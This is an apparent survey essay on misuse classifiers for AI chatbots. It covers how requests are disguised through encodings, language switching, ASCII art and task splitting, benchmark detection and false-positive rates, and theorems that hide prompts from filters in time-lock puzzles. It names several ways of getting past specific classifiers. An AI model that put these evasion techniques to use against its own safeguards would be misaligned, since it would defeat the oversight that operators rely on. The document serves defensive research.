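# Disguised Requests and Misuse Classifiers: Obfuscation, Language Switching and Split Tasks in Text and Code

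## What misuse classifiers do and how requests are disguised

A misuse classifier is an automated filter that labels a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or a piece of code as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants add these filters because training the underlying model to refuse harmful requests has never stopped every determined user. The filters matter most where a good answer could do serious damage, as with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. Users who want that kind of help often disguise their requests by encoding the text, translating it into another language, or splitting the job into pieces that each look innocent. How much a disguise reduces the share of misuse the filter catches depends on where the filter sits, how it works and what the disguise hides.

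### On the request, on the answer, or on both

Work on these filters usually starts from two tasks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines them as prompt moderation, which means checking whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation, which means checking whether the answer is unsafe given the request. A filter on the request can stop a harmful exchange before the model responds, but it has no access to what the model then produces. Only a filter on the answer can catch a case like the one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), where the answer to an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity drifts, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making the substance.

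Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so an answer filter must either hold the text back until it is complete or score it during writing. HaloGuard 2.0 scores each answer as it is written, computing a probability of harm at every token (a word or fragment of a word). It stops the answer when that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row.

A filter that checks a model's answers does not necessarily use them. In the first batch of training data that Lenin and colleagues assembled, about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so a filter could score well by looking only at the request. They tested for this with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A filter trained on conventional data got only 13.9% of the pairs right. A second round of training, on 106,043 answers built around the filter's own errors, helped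 considerably and cut false alarms by 38%. The flaw matters for disguised requests because a filter that in effect scores the request probably has the same blind spots as a request filter.

A classifier in the third position reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic's first published system, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got round it by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless without the request. Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the answer alongside the request. Paid testers found roughly half as many serious holes per query with the new classifier, though the comparison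 rests on 13 holes against 2.

### Four designs

A guard model is a language model trained specifically as a misuse classifier. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern by using one model to sort both requests and answers into a list of risk categories. Guard models now range from under a billion parameters, like HaloGuard 2.0, to 27 billion.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text along with a written instruction to decide whether it is harmful. It needs no special training, and the operator can change the policy by editing the instruction. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including both guard models and LLM judges. On plainly worded requests and answers, the best of each kind caught 93–96% of the harmful items, with no significant difference between the two, and the guard models ran about five times faster. On jailbreaks, which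 are prompts built to get past safeguards, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, which suggests that broad ability helps more when the text looks unusual. The closed frontier models among them cost ten to a hundred times more than the guard models.

An embedding-based detector does without a large language model. Reflex-Guard, by Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), shows the steps. A small encoder of 33 million parameters turns the request into a vector of 384 numbers, **x**, scaled to length one so that only its direction counts. A simple classifier then computes a probability of harm. In the logistic-regression version this is

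p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The system blocks the request if p reaches a chosen cut-off. The whole process takes 37.6 milliseconds, against 255 for Llama Guard 2. Encoded text lands close to harmless text in this space, however, so Reflex-Guard has to find and decode Base64 before computing the vector.

An activation probe costs even less to run. While a language model processes a request, its layers produce a long vector of numbers for each token, called activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest probe, which takes a weighted sum of each token's activations, averages the sums over the request, and compares the result with a cut-off. The answering model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. On cyber-attack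 requests, their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Probes may also be vulnerable to disguise, even though an answering model that has decoded a request should have some trace of its meaning in its activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) traces probes' decisions largely to trigger words and to the phrasing typical of harmful prompts. For one small Gemma model, accuracy on four sets of harmful prompts fell from about 99% to between 8% and 25% on versions that controlled for those patterns. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the architecture.

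Operators can usually combine designs. In a cascade, a classifier that takes little compute screens everything and passes the doubtful cases to one that takes more. Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors by sending 8% of cases from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either alone. Google now runs probes on Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions activation classifiers among the safeguards on its models, along with trained refusals and offline detection.

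### Recall, false positives and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does. Recall, also called the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Most classifiers produce a score, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Reflex-Guard's default threshold is 0.25, but Ahmed and colleagues had to lower it to 0.03 to catch one family of attacks that hides a request inside a harmless template.

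When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. If users learn a disguise that cuts recall to 50% and nothing else changes, it flags 50 harmful requests and still about 1,000 harmless ones.

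| | Recall 95% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 4.8% |

Ten times as many harmful requests get through, but the total number of flags falls only from about 1,095 to about 1,050, so an operator watching the number of alerts would hardly notice. Lowering the threshold might restore recall, but if that raised the false-positive rate to 1%, the service would block 10,000 harmless requests to catch at most 100 harmful ones.

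The cause is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. When it is tiny, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms, and overall accuracy becomes a useless measure because a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate in this example. Tom Fawcett made the same criticism of research on junk mail in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. The base rate for junk mail also varies over time. In one mailbox he cites, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

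Developers tend to fix the false-positive rate first, then get as much recall as they can at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. The 2025 system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests.

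Companies accept more false alarms when the potential harm is severe enough. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model have an adjustable "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These false alarms inconvenience users. When the company retuned the same model's biology filters in August 2026, the number of times the system handed a biology question to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

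Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed under the study's definition of success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates are not like for like, because studies differ in which requests they start from, who or what judges success, and how they count repeated tries. How studies count repeated tries can matter more than the other differences. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try works 63% of the time if the attacker gets 100 independent tries and needs only one success. The attack success rate is also not simply 100% minus recall, since a request can get past the classifier and still receive a refusal or a useless answer.

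### Three families of disguise

Obfuscation changes the surface of text or code while leaving its meaning or function recoverable. Take the sentence "The bakery opens at nine". In Base64, a standard way of writing computer data in plain characters, it becomes `VGhlIGJha2VyeSBvcGVucyBhdCBuaW5l`. In ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, it becomes "Gur onxrel bcraf ng avar". Milder versions misspell words, put spaces or dots inside them, or swap letters for lookalikes. Code allows the same thing:

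```
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)

def f(x):
    return sum(x) / len(x)
```

Both functions compute the same result, but the second lacks the names that showed what the first was for. Obfuscation removes the words and patterns the classifier was trained on.

Language switching moves a request into another natural or programming language, or mixes several. In Welsh, "The bakery opens at nine" becomes "Mae'r becws yn agor am naw". Any Welsh speaker can read this easily, but a classifier is less reliable in an unfamiliar language, especially one with little training text. Many authors treat language switching as a kind of obfuscation. Waibl and colleagues, for example, list "low-resource language" next to Base64 and ASCII art. It is useful to separate the two because they need different remedies. A preprocessor can undo Base64 exactly, as Reflex-Guard does, while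 handling Welsh takes either a classifier that has learned Welsh or a translation step that may lose some of the meaning.

Task splitting, or decomposition, divides a task into requests that each look acceptable. Someone planning a surprise party might ask in one conversation for a cake recipe for thirty people, in another for a polite message asking a friend to keep Saturday free, and in a third for the price of renting a village hall. None of these requests is encoded or in a foreign language, and none mentions a party. A classifier that scores one request at a time never receives the whole task, however capable it is. Only a stateful monitor, which judges a series of requests together, could connect them. The pieces can also be successive turns of one conversation. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, collected 1,364 attack conversations from students,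 with about three adversarial prompts in each, and stress that the intent often becomes clear only late in the conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the words of a question among the functions of a long program and told the model to put them back together. This is a borderline case between obfuscation and splitting, but it belongs with obfuscation because the classifier received every piece in a single request.

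### The same contest in spam and toxicity filters

Before chatbots, spammers disguised their messages to get past email filters, an arms race that Fawcett described more than twenty years ago. Early spam had predictable subject lines, and filters caught it by matching words. Spammers responded by putting stray punctuation inside words or breaking them up with formatting code that was invisible on screen. Some filters then stripped out this clutter and counted it as evidence of spam. Once filters weighed all the words in a message, spammers padded their mail with ordinary English. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied this padding in 2005 as the "good word" attack, and *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) recounts that they suspected periodic retraining was the only effective answer. Padding may have been more effective than disguising words. *A Comprehensive Analysis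 of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) summarizes one experiment in which breaking up and obscuring words had limited effect, while adding or substituting words greatly reduced accuracy.

Toxicity filters for online comments had the opposite weakness. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took insulting sentences from the demonstration site of Google's Perspective tool and altered only the insults. Doubling one letter lowered a sentence's toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and adding a dot inside a word lowered another from 86% to 2%. When they inserted "not" to negate the insults, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The tool responded to particular words in particular spellings. The test covered only a handful of sentences on one day in February 2017, so it shows that the weakness existed but gives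 little evidence of how common it was.

### When the reader is a model

People reading spam or abusive comments can easily see through a stray dot, but a disguised request to a chatbot works only if the model can understand it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the standard account of why such requests work. A language model first trains on a huge and varied body of text, from which it learns Base64, minor languages, ciphers and much else. Its safety training comes later and uses a far narrower set of examples. The model can therefore understand some inputs that it was never taught to refuse, and it answers them. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. Attacks based on this idea and on a second one, setting a model's helpfulness against its safety training, succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

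Those models are long out of date, and developers have since closed many of the specific gaps. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, trained their classifiers on harmful requests that had been translated, paraphrased or wrapped in known jailbreaks. The underlying idea is still relevant, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it again on the hypothesis that disguises a model resists individually can still succeed in combination.

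Wei and colleagues traced a model's failure to refuse to a gap between two stages of its training. A separate misuse classifier creates the same gap between two models. The classifier is usually smaller than the answering model because it has to run on all the traffic, so the answering model will be able to decode some inputs that the classifier cannot. Theorists have proved some general results about this situation. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a standard that small classifiers don't meet.

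The gap helps an attacker only if the disguise fools the classifier and the answering model still understands the request. Scrambling a request until no classifier could recognize it is easy, but then the answering model may not recognize it either. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for attempts in which the model misunderstood the request or went off topic. Classifier benchmarks often deliberately leave out the answering model. Waibl and colleagues, for example, score whether a filter flags a disguised prompt, but not whether the prompt would have worked on any model. That is reasonable for choosing a filter, but a prompt that a filter misses in such a test would not necessarily have led to misuse.

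Disguising a request can lower the quality of the model's answer, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported a loss of up to 91% for some attacks and found that it was no smaller in larger models, comparing Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On a set of hard science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another. If losses this large had persisted, defenders could have relied on them as a second line of defence.

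The 2025 result has not held in later work. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, against Claude models of increasing ability. On average, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from decoding ability, since Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The two results may be compatible if all three Llama models in the 2025 study were too weak to decode reliably, though the studies also used different attacks and tasks. The newer result rests on multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary trial on a longer task, in which the model worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%.

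Zhu and colleagues also tested the 28 methods against Anthropic's own classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most almost never got past it. Some elaborate ciphers evaded it 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. One automated attack evaded it 92–100% of the time and reduced ability by less than 5%. It leaves the question in plain text and adds a prefix tuned against the classifier, so the answering model has nothing to decode.

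## What theory says a filter can and cannot catch

Wei and colleagues informally proposed that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Cryptographers have since proved a version of this rule, showing that for some language models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. Older arguments from the theory of computation concern filters of any size. All of these results are about worst cases, so they give no detection rates, and what they imply for a deployed chatbot depends on whether it meets their assumptions.

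### Judging text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguished rules about the form of a text from rules about its meaning. A computer can check a rule about form, such as a list of banned words, exactly. Most misuse classifiers try to enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud, and Glukhov and colleagues argued that no filter can do this perfectly.

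Computer code gives the clearest case. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a rule forbids programs that print "hello", and a user asks for one that runs a long calculation and prints "hello" if the calculation ever ends. To classify it, the filter must know whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have finite memory and chatbots limit the length of texts, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

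Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. A cap on length removes the problem in principle, because a perfect filter could then be an enormous but finite list of the forbidden texts, though people may have no practical way to write it.

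Infinitely many mistakes can have an arbitrarily small total probability, so the theorem sets no positive lower bound on a filter's average error. For any probability distribution that describes normal use and any small δ > 0, some finite set of texts has total probability greater than 1 − δ. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. Building such a filter requires knowing which texts in the set are permitted, and for some rules no general procedure can determine this.

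Attackers don't draw their requests from normal use, however. Amer and colleagues suppose that a fraction α of uses are hostile, that a hostile user succeeds with probability σ, and that each success does damage of at least λ. The expected damage per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the filter is on average. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, as in the earlier figure, and half of them succeed, the expected damage is at least 50λ per million requests. The theory doesn't give values for α, σ or λ. Amer and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to write such rules as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

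For code, they also describe a way round the limit. A monitor that observes every action of a running program, and can stop each one, enforces a ban on specified actions exactly. To keep a program from printing "hello", for example, the monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will print it, because it can stop the program just before it does. This is useful for AI agents that run code on the provider's own machines, but not against a user who copies the code and runs it at home.

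### Text that only the recipient can read

Limits on length do not remove every difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues observe that encoding a message leaves its content intact for anyone who can decode it. If a filter should block "The bakery opens at nine", it should also block "Gur onxrel bcraf ng avar" when the user can read ROT13. If the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and the filter does not know which code the user has in mind, any permitted answer could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that consistently treated a message and its encoded versions alike would then have to permit every answer or none.

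This proof assumes a model that can apply any code without error. Models in 2023 often could not, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to fix this. The proof also assumes a filter that reads only the answer. An exchange classifier like Anthropic's reads the request too, including the instruction to encode, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such systems. The principle is also very demanding, since it rules out any text that might be a code for something harmful. An operator willing to block only what is probably harmful could still have a filter, though an imperfect one.

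Task splitting, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, needs no code. Even if the filter permits only two different answers, a user could in principle let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract any text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, the 24-character sentence "The bakery opens at nine" would take 192 requests, and a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000. A provider that counted requests per user would probably notice. Ordinary splitting takes far fewer requests, but the user must already know how the pieces fit together, which may be the knowledge they lack.

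Glukhov and colleagues conclude from these arguments that misuse is a security problem and that better machine learning alone will not solve it. Computer security has long handled problems that have no complete solution by controlling who can access what and by monitoring users, though a separate theorem deals with requests spread over accounts that the provider cannot link. Their conclusion is more robust than the impossibility proofs, because task splitting works even against a filter that judges each text correctly.

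### A message the filter has no time to open

None of this rules out a filter that is good enough. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a good filter can also be one that needs little computing power. In their setting, a filter checks each prompt before a model with much more computing power answers it. The filter's designers can query the model while training the filter but cannot see its internal workings. Filters in use generally fit that description.

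Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares it to a box that opens only after a set time. Anyone can lock a message in the box quickly, but opening it takes a fixed number of computing steps. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. The puzzle's maker has a secret shortcut, and cryptographers assume that nobody else does. Ball and colleagues note that decades of experience support this assumption but that it has no formal proof.

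Suppose an attacker locks a forbidden question in such a puzzle, which takes more time to open than the filter has but no more than the model has. Until someone opens the puzzle, its contents look like random numbers. A text generator uses random numbers to choose among possible next words. In the proof, the locked question replaces those numbers, and the resulting prompt reads like any other, perhaps a question about bakeries. To tell it from an ordinary prompt, the filter would have to tell the puzzle from true randomness, and it runs out of time first. The model has enough time to recover the question and answer it.

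A filter that rejected every doubtful prompt would also block ordinary users, because in the time it has, it can do little better than guess which prompts are disguised. The proof requires ordinary prompts to be varied enough to hide a puzzle in. Letting the filter rewrite prompts as well as reject them does not necessarily help. Ball and colleagues link that case to watermarks, which are hidden patterns in generated text. If a watermark can survive the edits the filter is allowed to make, a hidden question can survive them too.

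Ball and colleagues' result for answers is stronger in that the filter receives both the request and the answer and may run for longer than the model did. Even then, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful answers from safe ones. The result is also narrower, because the harm in these answers shows only in their consequences. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build if the harm in an answer is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a plainly written recipe for a poison.

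### From constructed models to deployed ones

The proof uses a specially constructed model, not a chatbot that anyone runs. Given any ordinary model, Ball and colleagues show how to build a second one that almost always behaves identically on ordinary prompts, but also checks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. In *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT class that Gluch taught, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the theorem therefore does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. Quanta Magazine overstates the result by saying that it should hold for any filter-based system.

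Ordinary chatbots don't examine a prompt's wording for the random numbers used to generate it, so an attacker has to tell the model to decode something, and the filter can see that instruction. The filter could flag the instruction without decoding anything, but it would also stop some people who have innocent reasons for sending encoded text. The theorem does not show how many.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend proving a result about an artificial model by arguing that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for any model. One counterexample defeats such a filter. This is a good argument about a government auditor who distrusts the company, and Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights. It is weaker for a company filtering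 prompts to a model that it trained itself and has reason to think contains no hidden puzzle-solver.

They also defend the artificial model by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million, in which the thief exploited a seemingly contrived flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theft is a fair warning against dismissing a weakness because it looks academic. Their small experiments are less persuasive. Simple ciphers helped jailbreak prompts get past two small guard models in most cases, but those models already missed many of the unencoded prompts. Undoing a simple cipher also takes hardly any computing, so a filter that fails on one mainly lacks training. Developers can fix that, but training can't give a filter enough time to open a time-lock puzzle.

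The theorem is also less exact about the gap in computation between filter and model than its summaries suggest. If the model takes t steps per token, the proof rules out filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. For example, if t were a trillion and ε were 0.5, the proof would rule out filters that take well under a million steps. It would not rule out a filter that takes ten billion steps, a hundredth of the model's computation, though it might if ε were close to 1. Ball and colleagues nonetheless conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability", which is more than they proved.

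### Which replies survive

The 2025 paper on the impossibility of separating intelligence from judgment concludes that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. In *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch (2025) states this more carefully, saying that filters without access to the model's workings are not enough when they are the only safeguard. That version is sound as a claim about guarantees, but it does not establish how often a filter fails or how much effort an attacker needs to make it fail.

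An operator could respond by checking the answer as well. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule this out, since the model constructed for it answers the hidden question in plain language, and an ordinary filter on the answer could catch that. Checking the answer works less well if the user can get it encoded too. The operator would then have to block answers that the filter cannot read, which would again affect some innocent users.

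The main theorem also does not rule out a filter as capable as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald confirm this but list reasons for caution. If the filter were that good, the operator could use it in place of the untrusted model, and someone would still have to make sure that the filter was safe. The point about replacement is weaker for misuse, where the operator mostly distrusts the user, and a second copy of the model might be worth running on the most dangerous topics. Their other worry, that attackers could design inputs to fool the filter, is better supported. The automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's classifier with the question in plain text, so a lack of decoding power cannot explain the failure.

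Ball and colleagues also describe variants that defeat any efficient filter, even one stronger than the model. These require the model to share a secret key with the attacker, or to hold a private key that matches a public one. They therefore apply to a sabotaged model and have little to do with a company trying to save money on its classifier.

Reading the model's internal state is probably the most promising response, because the theorem assumes a filter that has no access to it. Once a model has solved a puzzle, the recovered question must exist somewhere in its computation, where an activation probe might find it. Glukhov and colleagues also left such methods out of their analysis, though they doubted that anyone could guarantee the methods' reliability. No theorem here shows that a probe will recognize the question, and only experiments can establish how well probes hold up against determined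 attackers.

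## Benchmark tests of obfuscated text requests

A static test is the easiest way to measure detection rates, which the theorems on filters don't provide. Researchers disguise a fixed set of harmful requests, run each through a classifier, and count how many it flags.

### Harmful requests and harmless controls

The researchers begin with requests that nobody would call innocent, and a program applies the same transformation to each. Base64 and ROT13 change nearly every letter. Leetspeak swaps letters for digits, so that "the bakery opens at nine" becomes "7h3 b4k3ry 0p3n5 47 n1n3". Look-alike substitution replaces a Latin letter with one from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а". A person notices nothing, but the computer receives a different character. A character picture, usually called ASCII art, draws each letter out of other characters. This one spells "HI":

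```
#   #  #####
#   #    #
#####    #
#   #    #
#   #  #####
```

Recall on disguised harmful requests can be misleading by itself, because a classifier that flags anything odd-looking gets 100%. A careful test therefore also applies the same transformation to harmless requests and measures the false-positive rate on them. If a classifier flags 80% of the harmful requests in Base64 and 80% of the harmless ones, a flag shows only that the text was in Base64, which a one-line rule could detect. Flagging all Base64 text might be sensible for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it would be a nuisance in a coding assistant, whose users have ordinary reasons to paste in encoded data.

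*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), describes a benchmark called BELLS. In January and February 2025, they used it to compare a handful of purpose-built detectors with general-purpose models that they asked whether a prompt was harmful. The general-purpose models did better overall. Most of the detectors recognized known jailbreak templates and little else. Some flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it came inside such a template, but often passed a plain question about making a bomb. One detector, LLM Guard, did well against elaborate fictional scenarios but caught 0% of requests in Base64 or hexadecimal.

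The BELLS score gave half its weight to false alarms on plain harmless requests and a quarter each to recall on plain and disguised harmful ones. It left out disguised harmless requests, such as the one about hot chocolate, on the grounds that a disguise makes even an innocent request ambiguous. A detector could therefore flag every disguised prompt without losing points.

### Thirteen disguises and 33 systems

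Its successor, BELLS-O, does count them. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless because they want to measure whether a system detects harm.

They took 720 short, direct requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, and put each through nine kinds of disguise:

- an encoding, such as Base64, ROT13 or leetspeak
- translation into a language with little training text
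- burial inside structured data such as XML
- a character picture
- breaks or stray characters inside sensitive words
- a nonsense string at the end
- a scenario that uses one of five role-play or persuasion techniques
- a place at the end of a list of innocent questions and answers
- a place in the middle of such a list

There are thirteen techniques if the five scenario techniques are counted separately. Nine versions of each of the 720 requests would make 6,480 prompts, but 74 translations still failed a quality check after five attempts, which left 6,406. Waibl and colleagues added two published collections of jailbreak prompts and 9,069 prompts they made with BET, an existing tool for combining disguises, for 19,049 in all.

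Only 19 of the 33 systems in BELLS-O were tested on disguised requests: fourteen general-purpose models acting as LLM judges, and five small detectors built to spot jailbreaks or injected instructions. The guard models that matched the best LLM judges on plain requests were not among them, because Waibl and colleagues ran each specialized system only on the job it was built for. BELLS-O therefore does not show how well a good guard model, such as the leading Qwen3Guard, handles Base64. Of the five specialized detectors, only Lakera Guard, a commercial product, was also tested on plain requests, so the results for specialized systems on plain and on disguised requests mostly concern different products.

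On harmless disguised requests, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the five specialized detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. Lakera Guard was the extreme case, with the highest recall of the 19 systems (95.3%) and a false-positive rate of 81.9%. If a service received 1,000 disguised requests and 100 were harmful, Lakera Guard would flag about 95 of the harmful requests and 737 of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the highest recall of the general-purpose models (90.5%) and a false-positive rate of 15.9%, would flag about 90 harmful requests and 143 harmless ones.

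Those averages mix encodings with role-play and other wrappers, so the results for single techniques, which come only from the 6,406 prompts, are more informative. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate, in percent.

| System | Encoded text | Broken-up words | Character pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9 / 0 | 93.5 / 0 | 11.6 / 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.0 / 1.0 | 87.1 / 0 | 7.9 / 0 |
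| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5 / 91.9 | 89.1 / 5.0 | 39.8 / 27.3 |
| Lakera Guard | 75.0 / 58.0 | 94.4 / 68.0 | 43.1 / 44.0 |
| PIGuard | 79.5 / 79.0 | 39.0 / 51.0 | 90.0 / 88.0 |
| LLM Guard | 54.7 / 43.0 | 38.4 / 59.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0 / 0 | 18.5 / 13.0 | 0 / 0 |

PIGuard flagged 79.5% of harmful encoded text and 79.0% of harmless encoded text, so its flags carry almost no information about harm. Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier from Meta, flagged no encoded requests of either kind. LLM Guard, which scored 0% on Base64 in 2025, now catches some harmful encoded requests but also flags 43% of harmless ones. Lakera Guard separated harmful from harmless encoded text best of the five classifiers, but the gap between its two flag rates was only 17 percentage points.

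The best general-purpose models did far better. GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of encoded harmful requests without a false alarm, slightly more than the 89.5% it caught on the plain test, though the two tests share only some of their requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also caught more than 91% with no false alarms. Capable models can evidently recognize most harmful requests written in simple ciphers, which supports the view that filters miss them because of their training and size rather than because such requests are inherently undetectable.

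Among general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini caught only 29% of encoded requests, while the smaller GPT-5-nano caught 93.6%. Waibl and colleagues ran all the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed and asked for a one-word verdict, which may have handicapped models that need to work through a cipher step by step.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly every encoded request, harmful or harmless. Anthropic's safety classifiers can stop a request sent through its interface, and the benchmark counts each stop as a "harmful" verdict, so the Claude results reflect both the model and the classifiers. Excluding these stops lowers Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on all disguised harmless requests from 14.4% to 3.5%. The short instruction given to all the models also worked poorly for Claude, and a longer one raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on plain requests by ten points.

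Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests drawn as pictures made of text characters, and median recall was 11.6%. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless pictures, respectively. This is a real blind spot, but the low recall probably overstates the danger, because BELLS-O draws the entire request as a picture, which an answering model may also be unable to read.

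Most of the BET prompts stack two or more disguises. The general-purpose models' median recall was 85.3% on prompts with one disguise and 88.5% on those with three or more, so stacking did not help the attacker. False positives rose from 2.8% to 23.2%, apparently because more elaborate disguises made the models more likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not. The evidence is limited because all the harmful BET prompts come from ten requests and all the harmless ones disguise the same sentence. It also covers only classifiers, and stacked disguises might still get past an answering model's own refusals.

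Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models from the same families and found that the newer or larger model improved mainly on false alarms. It flagged fewer harmless requests in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer harmful ones. GPT-5.4, for example, had a false-positive rate of 12.5% against 15.9% for GPT-5.2, and recall of 86.4% against 90.5%. The only large gain in recall was 18.5 points, for gpt-oss-120b over gpt-oss-20b, and it shrinks to 11.1 points if written refusals count as blocks. These results suggest that detection depends on more than decoding ability. Greater capability does seem to help a system decode text, as the gap between Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-5.2 suggests. Beyond that level, how readily a model labels a request harmful probably depends more on how its developer trained it.

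The requests may favour some systems. An uncensored model from the French company Mistral wrote 350 of the 620 harmful ones, and in an early run on plain requests, a small Mistral model won by a wide margin, with about 97% recall. The researchers suspected a connection, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase the synthetic requests. The winner's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. They attributed the drop to a model's ability to recognize statistical traces of a related model's writing.

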